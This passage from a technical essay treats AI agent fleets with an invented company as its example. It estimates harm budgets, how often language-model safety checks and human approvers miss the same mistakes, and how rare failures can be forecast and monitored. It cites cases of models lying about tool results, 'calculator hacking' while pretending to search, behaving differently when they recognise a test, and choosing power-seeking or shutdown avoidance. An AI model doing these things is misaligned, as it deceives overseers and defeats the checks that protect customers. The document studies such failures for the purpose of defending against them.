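The β*m* term covers misses with a shared cause, and the squared term covers independent misses that happen to coincide. If β is 0.1 and *m* is 0.11, 2.1% of mistakes get past both checks, which leaves about 6 harms a year. If β is above roughly 0.25, the pair no longer meets the ceiling.

Agents can fail together when they receive the same bad information. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that running several copies of the last agent in a chain can't mask an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. If an earlier agent attaches the wrong account to a request, three refund agents may agree to pay the wrong person.

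### Language models tend to miss the same mistakes

Some designs for reliable agents assume that repeated calls to a model fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) justifies this by giving each call a different random seed, which determines its random choices, but also analyses the case where the assumption is relaxed. Measurements of different models, which should have less in common than copies of the same model, suggest that independence is a bad default assumption.

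*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the most relevant test. It measured how well automatic checks stop dangerous agent actions, using 560 actions that a good check should block, four language models as judges, and a conventional program with 174 rules that look for suspicious text patterns. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. In the beta-factor formula, that corresponds to a β of about 0.46, which would leave the fleet with 15 serious harms a year.

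Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that uses correlation instead of a beta factor. For two checks with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ whose misses have correlation *ρ*,

chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

They had 15 models judge whether fixed claims were true. When they read the models' internal activity with a simple statistical probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. These tasks are very different from checking refunds, so the table below is only a guide to how much correlation could matter. It assumes that each of the invented fleet's two checks catches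 89%.

| Relationship between the two checks | Mistakes both miss | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2% | 3.5 |
| A tenth of misses share a cause | 2.1% | 6 |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 3.8% | 11 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 4.7% | 14 |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 5.0% | 15 |
| Both always miss the same mistakes | 11% | 32 |

Using two models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from one family (8.9% against 9.8% of false claims), because the models' individual error rates mattered more than the correlation between their errors. Correlation matters more when checks are very accurate, because the independent part of the joint miss rate shrinks with the square of each model's miss rate, while the correlated part shrinks only in proportion to it. But Yang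 also found no clear advantage in mixing vendors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, the second may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors the first misses, even though each misses fewer overall.

Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges as

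effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

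Even when a company accounts for the correlation between pairs of checks, a large panel can look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, but the result suggests that some cases make every model fail, and a company can't find out how many by testing checks in pairs.

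Combining different kinds of check looks more promising. In Yang's test, the rule-based program missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. At that rate, the hypothetical fleet would cause about four serious harms a year. But the sample was too small to prove independence. On risky code collected by another team, every check missed most cases, and the misses of the rules and judges overlapped much more.

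Yang also shows why a team shouldn't get credit for improving its own check until somebody has tested the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the program's miss rate by a fifth, but the stack caught nothing new because other checks were already catching those mistakes. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance. Until a company has measured its own stack, it would be prudent to assume that two language models provide little more protection than one.

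### Human approval as a check

Many checks refer an action to a person instead of blocking it themselves. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every referral counted as a catch, but 9.8% if none did. The value of such a check therefore depends on how well the person reading the referral spots mistakes.

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It used to ask users to approve many of its commands, but in "auto mode" a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of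 the time, and the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Using both checks would have been barely better than using the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. So 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both, compared with 116 that got past the classifier alone. In the invented fleet, adding reviewers like these to the classifier would cut serious harms from 32 a year to about 30.

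These figures also suggest that the last safeguard in the earlier cost example may be less effective than assumed. In that example, staff approval cut serious harms from 10 to 4 for $3 million a year. If staff caught 13.6% of mistakes, 8.6 harms would remain, and each one prevented would cost $2.2 million.

The testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But its data from real use are consistent with that result. Users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. People evidently scrutinise some decisions, and a company will probably get more from asking them a few important questions than hundreds of routine ones.

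Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

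Earlier results for the classifier were worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that it had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted while trying to be helpful. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. At those rates, the invented fleet would cause between 24 and 88 serious harms a year, well above the ceiling even at the low end. These real mistakes may be a better guide than the August experiment, whose commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, because an email to the wrong customer looks much like an email to the right one.

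In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it erase the project's history. Another model given the same conversation could easily make the same mistake, which is one plausible source of the correlations above.

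False alarms limit how strict a check can be. The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The full system blocked just 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

At a rate of 0.4%, the invented company would wrongly block 40,000 actions a day if it checked all 10 million, and staff would need about 670 hours a day to spend a minute on each. Claude Code avoids most of this work by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try a safer route. It stops for a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

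The company could instead check only the 80,000 irreversible actions, which would produce 320 false alarms a day but miss mistakes that start with an ordinary action. Serious mistakes would still turn up less than once a day, so a reviewer would see more than 400 false alarms for each real one. The testers' attention faded quickly, so the company shouldn't count that reviewer as another 89% check.

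### Budgets for sessions, accounts and customers

A limit on single actions can miss harm that builds up over many. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to restart a service but does so so often that nobody can use it. They propose limiting both single actions, such as $200 per transfer, and the total across a task, such as three emails.

Suppose the invented company has a second model review every refund of $1,000 or more. An agent about to pay $2,500 to the wrong person could send five refunds of $500 instead, and none would trigger a review. The agent might split the payment because the payment system rejects larger amounts, without trying to evade the rule. The victim would still lose $2,500, which puts the incident in the most severe class.

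Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, a different author from the Chen who tested 67 models, proposes a solution borrowed from insurance. Before an agent acts, ordinary software makes a cautious estimate of the possible loss, called a reserve, and deducts it from a shared account:

remaining budget = starting budget − reserves for all earlier actions

If the next action doesn't fit within the remaining budget, the software substitutes something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve. It counts the pieces of a split refund as one exposure, so five small refunds draw on the same budget as one large one. It also updates the account in a single step, so two agents working at the same time can't both use the same remaining budget.

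In a simulation of five customer service cases, agents with no controls caused an average loss of $302. With a budget of 400 units, the loss fell to $52, and the agents could still use 63% of their authority, weighted by how consequential each action was. With 1,000 units, they could do everything they proposed and the loss returned to $302, so a large budget may provide no protection. Five simulated cases are too few to show how well this would work in a real company.

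The company also has to decide what each account covers. If it opens a new account for each session, an agent can spread five refunds over five sessions and get five budgets. With one account per customer, an agent can still send money from several customers to the same stranger. The guarantee against splitting described in *Insuring Every Action* applies only within one account, so a sensible design would keep overlapping accounts for the session, the customer and the recipient, and require every action to fit within all of them.

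These per-customer budgets should count things that software can detect immediately, such as dollars refunded or records emailed. They can't simply be shares of the harm ceiling, because ten harms divided among 15.2 million customers leave almost nothing for each. The company also needs a separate limit for a fault that hits the whole fleet at once, since a $1,000 allowance for every customer adds up to $15.2 billion.

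### When an average hides harm to one group

A fleet can stay within its ceiling while most of the harm falls on a small share of customers. Suppose that 2% of the invented company's customers, or 304,000 people, write in a language its agents handle badly, and that they suffer six of the year's ten serious harms. The average yearly risk across all customers is 1 in 1.5 million, but it is about 1 in 51,000 for this group and 1 in 3.7 million for everyone else.

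Checks can also be less reliable on some kinds of cases than others. The rule-based program in Yang's test missed 13.4% of dangerous actions overall, but it missed about 6% on two sets of cases and 53% on a third, which covered cloud systems and other areas its rules weren't written for. A company that budgeted for 13.4% would badly underestimate the risk to customers whose requests mostly resembled the third set.

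A company that divides the budget by cost can create the same problem deliberately. In the earlier example, the cheapest division allowed six harms from 4.4 million refunds and two from 23.4 million emails, so a refund was 16 times as risky as an email. Customers who return a lot of goods would bear most of that risk so that the company could save money. Banerjee and Raju add that the same behaviour can harm some users more than others. Wrongly withholding $900 may be a nuisance to a business but leave a pensioner unable to pay the rent.

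Ten harms a year are too few to reveal most of these differences. If risk were equal, a group with 2% of customers would suffer two or more of the ten harms in about 1.6% of years. A company that compared 50 such groups would find this in nearly one group a year on average, even though it would look suspicious in a group examined alone.

The 292 mistakes that agents propose each year are more informative. A 2% group should account for about six of them, so 17 or 18 would be strong evidence of a problem. But the company normally learns of a proposed mistake only when a check catches it. If the checks are also worse for that group, the company may record misleadingly few near misses, so it will also have to inspect a sample of the group's completed actions.

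It is better to keep the overall ceiling and add an upper limit on the risk to any identifiable group than to require the same failure rate for every group, because a company could equalize the rates by making its service worse for the groups that now have fewer failures. For the invented fleet, a limit of 1 in 500,000 a year would allow three times the average risk but rule out the 1 in 51,000 in the example. The limit would sometimes force the company to spend more per harm prevented, or to send a small group's requests to human staff until the agents improve.

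## Showing that the rate is met before full deployment

Before deploying all 10,000 agents, the invented company wants evidence that they will meet its target of 3.4 serious harms per 10 million irreversible actions. The most direct evidence would be a long trial in which they harm nobody.

### The rule of three

By the earlier formula, *n* independent actions that each have probability *p* of causing harm have a chance of roughly exp(−*np*) of causing none. Setting that chance to 5% gives

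exp(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the true error rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, a run of *n* actions without an error would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 3 ÷ *n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate after such a run, and call this the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* when they note that a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

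The invented fleet needs 3 ÷ (3.4 per 10 million), or about 8.8 million irreversible actions without a serious harm. At 80,000 a day, that takes 110 days. A larger fleet would accumulate actions faster, but it would also need a stricter target to stay under the same ceiling, and the two effects cancel:

years of clean operation needed = 3 ÷ harm ceiling

| Irreversible actions a day | Target rate for 10 harms a year | Clean actions needed | Time at full volume |
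|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.4 in a million | 880,000 | 110 days |
| 80,000 | 3.4 in 10 million | 8.8 million | 110 days |
| 800,000 | 3.4 in 100 million | 88 million | 110 days |

For a disaster that the company would tolerate once in 5,000 years, the same formula gives 15,000 years.

A small pilot takes much longer, because the target rate depends on the volume the company plans to reach. If the company started with 1% of its agents, they would take 30 years to perform the 8.8 million irreversible actions needed to get an answer. Agents exactly at the target rate would be expected to harm three people over those actions, however long they took.

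The test is also hard to pass. Agents exactly at the target would pass it without a harm only 5% of the time. Agents that cause 2.3 harms a year, less than a quarter of the target, would pass half the time. Only agents that cause about one harm every three years or fewer would have at least a 90% chance of passing. One harm during the trial is therefore weak evidence that the agents miss the target, though a clean trial is good evidence that they meet it.

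If a harm occurs, the company can extend the trial. The upper bound is 4.74 ÷ *n* after one harm and 6.30 ÷ *n* after two, so the trial would have to last 173 days or 230 days, respectively. The company should decide on such extensions beforehand. If it plans to stop at 110 days but extends the trial to 173 when a harm occurs, agents exactly at the target pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

These figures assume that harms are independent and that the company finds out about every one. If each incident harmed five people on average, a ceiling of 10 harms a year would allow only two incidents, and the clean run would have to last 18 months. If the company noticed only half of its serious harms, it would need 220 days without noticing any. It would also have to wait after the trial for late discoveries, since some silent failures in the personal-assistant study described earlier took weeks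 to surface.

### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Safety engineers had run into these limits by 1993, when Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an aircraft computer that is allowed no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single computer would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average, and a sound estimate of the rate would need more than one failure.

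Fixing bugs as they appear isn't enough to show that the rate is met. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out from the program's behaviour takes another long run without failures. If the invented company rewrote its agents' instructions after a harm in the trial, it couldn't simply add the harm-free days before the change to those after it.

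The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that these cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing driverless cars were at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. By June 2026, about a decade after the 2016 paper, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, which is close to that distance.

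Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a company needs about 96 events. For road deaths at the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving nonstop. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a specialist mailing list, asked why anyone would use only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The contributor is right about the time, but the larger fleet would still need 96 fatal accidents to measure the rate. The invented company, at 10 harms a year, would need almost ten years to measure its rate that precisely.

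Butler and Finelli also warn against inferring a very low rate from parts that engineers have tested separately. Suppose that two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers could easily conclude that the programs were independent. The same problem applies to two checks on an agent's payments.

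### What earlier evidence can add

A company usually has some evidence about its agents before a trial, such as records from an older version or knowledge that the developer's previous models behaved well. It can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with the trial's results.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For that observer,

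chance of no failure for a further time *t* = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 110 clean days, the invented company would therefore have an even chance of another 110 and a 23% chance of a clean year. This is consistent with the rule of three, because a fleet can cause one or two harms a year and still be well within a ceiling of 10.

In the simplest version of the model, prior evidence works like extra clean time added to *t*₀. If the company's earlier experience were worth 60 clean days, it would need only 50 more, but the figure of 60 is hard to justify. In one example, engineers want a program to have an even chance of lasting a million hours but are willing to test it for only 1,000. The test then adds almost no evidence, so they must already believe the program has about that chance before they start testing.

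A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If all of its last *n* products met a standard, and we know nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in 12 chance that the new model is worse than required. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The same problem arises with a new version of a language model.

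Conservative Bayesian inference is a more cautious method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that engineers state only the lowest rate they consider possible and how confident they are that the rate is below some value. Many prior beliefs would fit that statement, so the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after testing. If engineers are already fairly confident, this can still reduce testing to a feasible amount. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares the method with the driving figures above and gets 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

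The saving in test miles disappears if the cars cause deaths. In another example, the cars cause 43 deaths, the number expected over about 5 billion miles if they are 20% safer than human drivers. The conservative method then requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives, because the worst prior belief that fits the engineers' statement is now very pessimistic. The extra testing seems reasonable for a method without a hidden optimistic assumption, but a company can't assume in advance that the shorter test will be enough.

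### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli are pessimistic, but they allow that engineers could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input. They thought this would seldom help, because aircraft computers handle many inputs a second and somebody has to decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

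Agents fit the exception better than flight computers do, because a company can run thousands of copies at once on simulated work, without harming customers. The invented fleet would need about 55 million simulated tasks to produce 8.8 million irreversible actions. At an invented price of 10 cents per task, the test would cost $5.5 million, which a company saving $91 million a year could afford.

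Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so other doubts now mattered more. Two of these doubts are serious problems for agents. One is whether the simulated environment behaves like the real one. The other is whether the "test oracle", meaning whatever judges each result, can be trusted.

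### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test with no failures still contains information about how close the agents came to failing. Because a language model's choice of words is partly random, the same request may produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast what will happen at a much larger scale. Their method has four steps:

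1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand requests of the sort that the deployed model will receive.
2. For each request, estimate the probability *p* that the model responds in the harmful way. They call this the elicitation probability.
3. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share of requests that score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

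The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under this theory, −log *p* for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If *p* is the chance of harm, −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will produce harm about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests, with one answer to each, would probably have shown nothing wrong.

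Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. They used samples of 900 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were that close. They also forecast how often models would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, and their predicted probabilities for the worst instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average.

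A tenfold error is large for a budget, since it could mean 100 harms a year instead of 10. Some forecasts were off by much more, and the average error for the worst request was a factor of about 50. The method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample. Because the line depends on only ten points, a different sample of requests can change the forecast considerably.

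The experiments extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones. They therefore don't cover attackers who adapt to the model or customers who begin to use it differently. To stay within the 1,000-fold limit, the invented company would need at least 29,200 different situations to forecast a year of 29.2 million irreversible actions. In their most realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers to each request. At that rate, the company would need between 2.9 million and 14.6 million samples, possibly more than the 8.8 million clean actions it was trying to avoid.

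### Making rare failures common

Estimating a tiny probability for each situation is the computationally intensive step. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make a less safe copy of the model, collect harmful answers from it, and then correct for the difference between the copy and the original.

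To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to its activity while it writes. They search for a version that produces harmful answers often but otherwise stays close to the original. Each harmful answer from the copy then gets a weight equal to the probability that the original would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would:

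estimated rate = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

Here *k* is the number of samples, *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if not, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the copy give that answer. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the copy than from the original. In 500 samples, about 50 answers will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

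On requests for harmful help, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also show that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

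Harmless-looking changes in wording mattered just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, paraphrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A company that tested only one phrasing of each customer request could badly underestimate its risk, even if it measured the risk from that phrasing precisely.

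The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested small models that answer a single message without extended reasoning. For a long task, each weight is a product of many ratios and can vary so much that the estimate is useless. Angell and colleagues also checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so the experiment can't confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000. The invented fleet's target is about 300 times lower than that.

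A company without access to the model can apply the same idea to its safeguards by planting mistakes. In the earlier example, the agents propose 292 serious mistakes a year and the checks may miss at most 3.4% of them. By the rule of three, the company could show this with about 88 planted mistakes, provided the checks caught them all. This also tests the checks together, so the company doesn't have to assume they fail independently. But the result applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed 17% of real dangerous actions compared with 11% of planted commands. The company would also need a sound estimate of how many mistakes the agents propose.

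### Replaying real conversations

Companies that already run an older model have a better source of realistic tests in that model's conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, and replace the last reply in each with one written by the new model. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and language-model graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to check whether the forecasts were right.

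The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool or producing disallowed sexual content. The team fixed its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. Forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective.

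OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the rates of behaviors predicted by simulation with the actual rates after release. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

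The high correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecast that repeated the previous model's rates did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Simulation was more useful where rates had changed, and operators most need to know about those changes before switching models. It gave the closer forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

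Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as differences in the software that ran the model. If the simulation had reproduced the real system perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences more easily than they can predict customer behavior.

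Replaying conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its actions change things. If the invented company let an untested agent issue real refunds, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. But the agent can't continue without a response from the payment system.

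Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 runs by coding agents that OpenAI staff had used. The simulating model had access to the tools' outputs from the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool calls and responses. It also had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a model the real and simulated versions of a run and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulation for the real run 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. Rates of misbehaviour in simulated runs were also close to those in real ones. This is good evidence that simulated tools can work, at least for coding, where a copy of the code can provide exact responses to many of the agent's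 requests. A customer account is harder to reconstruct if the customer, the bank and other staff have changed it since.

A company with no earlier conversations must use someone else's. Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found that predictions were typically within a factor of about three. But errors for the six categories most relevant to agents were about 37 times larger than for the rest, because the old conversations rarely involve tools. The invented company would do better to replay cases its former staff handled.

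Deployment simulation can't show that a model meets a very low target. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate roughly 15 times the hypothetical fleet's target for irreversible actions. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more evidence than counting a known one. With 700,000 conversations, the team could expect to detect a new kind only if it occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, assuming the audit caught every kind that appeared ten times or more.

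Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The earlier formula gives about a 10% chance of it appearing at least once. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does with answers. This helps only if the old conversations contain the situations that trigger the failure.

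Each new model also needs its own evidence. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each arrived within 100 days of the model before it in the study, so a company that always used the latest one would never have completed a 110-day trial. Simulation suits that pace much better, though it can't measure such low rates.

### When the grader errs more often than the agents

Nobody can read millions of simulated actions, so a language model usually has to grade them. When failures are rare, even an accurate grader produces mostly false alarms. If one action in a million is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure.

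The table assumes that the grader catches every real failure.

| Real failures per million actions | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

This grader would look almost perfect on a benchmark where a tenth of the cases are failures, because 99% of its alarms would be real. But if it checked the work of a very reliable fleet, 99.9% of its alarms would be false.

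A company can't fix this by subtracting the expected number of false alarms. Suppose earlier tests put the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, give or take a tenth of that figure. The uncertainty is then 100 alarms per million actions, a hundred times the number of real failures, so someone has to examine each alarm. A simulated trial of 8.8 million irreversible actions would produce about 8,800 alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 730 hours, which would be feasible for the invented company. But at the target rate only three of the 8,800 would be real, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands after far fewer routine ones.

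Failures that the grader misses are more dangerous than false alarms, because they make the agents look safer than they are. If the grader catches 80% of serious harms, the company needs 137 clean days instead of 110. If the grader always misses a particular kind of harm, such as a plausible email to the wrong customer, more testing with that grader won't reveal it. Williams and colleagues add that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and may lose that ability if future models reason less openly.

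Grader error could also go unnoticed in OpenAI's results, because the same graders labelled conversations before and after release. A grader that wrongly flagged 20 replies per 100,000 would probably do so both times, and the forecast would still look accurate. The 0.91 correlation shows that simulation can predict what the graders will flag, but not how many of those flags are correct. OpenAI had, however, validated the graders separately.

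The most practical remedy is to plant known failures among the simulated actions and count how many the grader and the human reviewers catch. Reading a random sample of the actions that the grader passed is impractical when serious harms are this rare. If the agents were exactly at the target and the grader missed a fifth of serious harms, reviewers would have to read about 15 million actions, on average, to find one missed harm.

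## Running the budget after launch

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so the invented company has to keep measuring once all 10,000 agents are at work. It counts failures in each class, alerts someone when they happen too often, follows a policy written in advance, and regularly reviews whether the limits still make sense. Google uses weekly summaries to set priorities and quarterly reports to plan larger projects. It also wants product managers, developers and operations staff to agree to the policy before anyone needs it. If they won't, Google suspects the target is wrong.

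### Alerts for common failures

If the company sets a 99.9% objective for nuisances, the failures that the system corrects by itself, the fleet is allowed 10,000 a day, or 300,000 in 30 days. Software can count them as they happen.

The simplest alarm would sound whenever more than 0.1% of actions failed over ten minutes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calculates that such an alarm could go off 144 times a day in a service that still met its target. Google recommends alerts based on the burn rate:

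burn rate = observed failure rate ÷ permitted failure rate

share of budget used = burn rate × length of window ÷ length of budget period

The budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. The table applies Google's suggested thresholds to the invented fleet.

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Nuisances in long window | Share of 30-day budget | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
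| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 6,000 | 2% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 15,000 | 5% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 30,000 | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 30,000 | 10% | Open a ticket |

An alert goes off only if the burn rate is above the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the failures have used enough budget to matter, and the short window shows that they are still happening. The short window also lets the one-hour alert stop about five minutes after engineers fix the fault, when it could otherwise keep sounding for almost an hour.

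The slower alerts catch problems that the fast one misses. If a company's only alert fired at a burn rate of 36 over one hour, a service with a burn rate of 35 would use up its monthly budget in 20.5 hours without triggering it.

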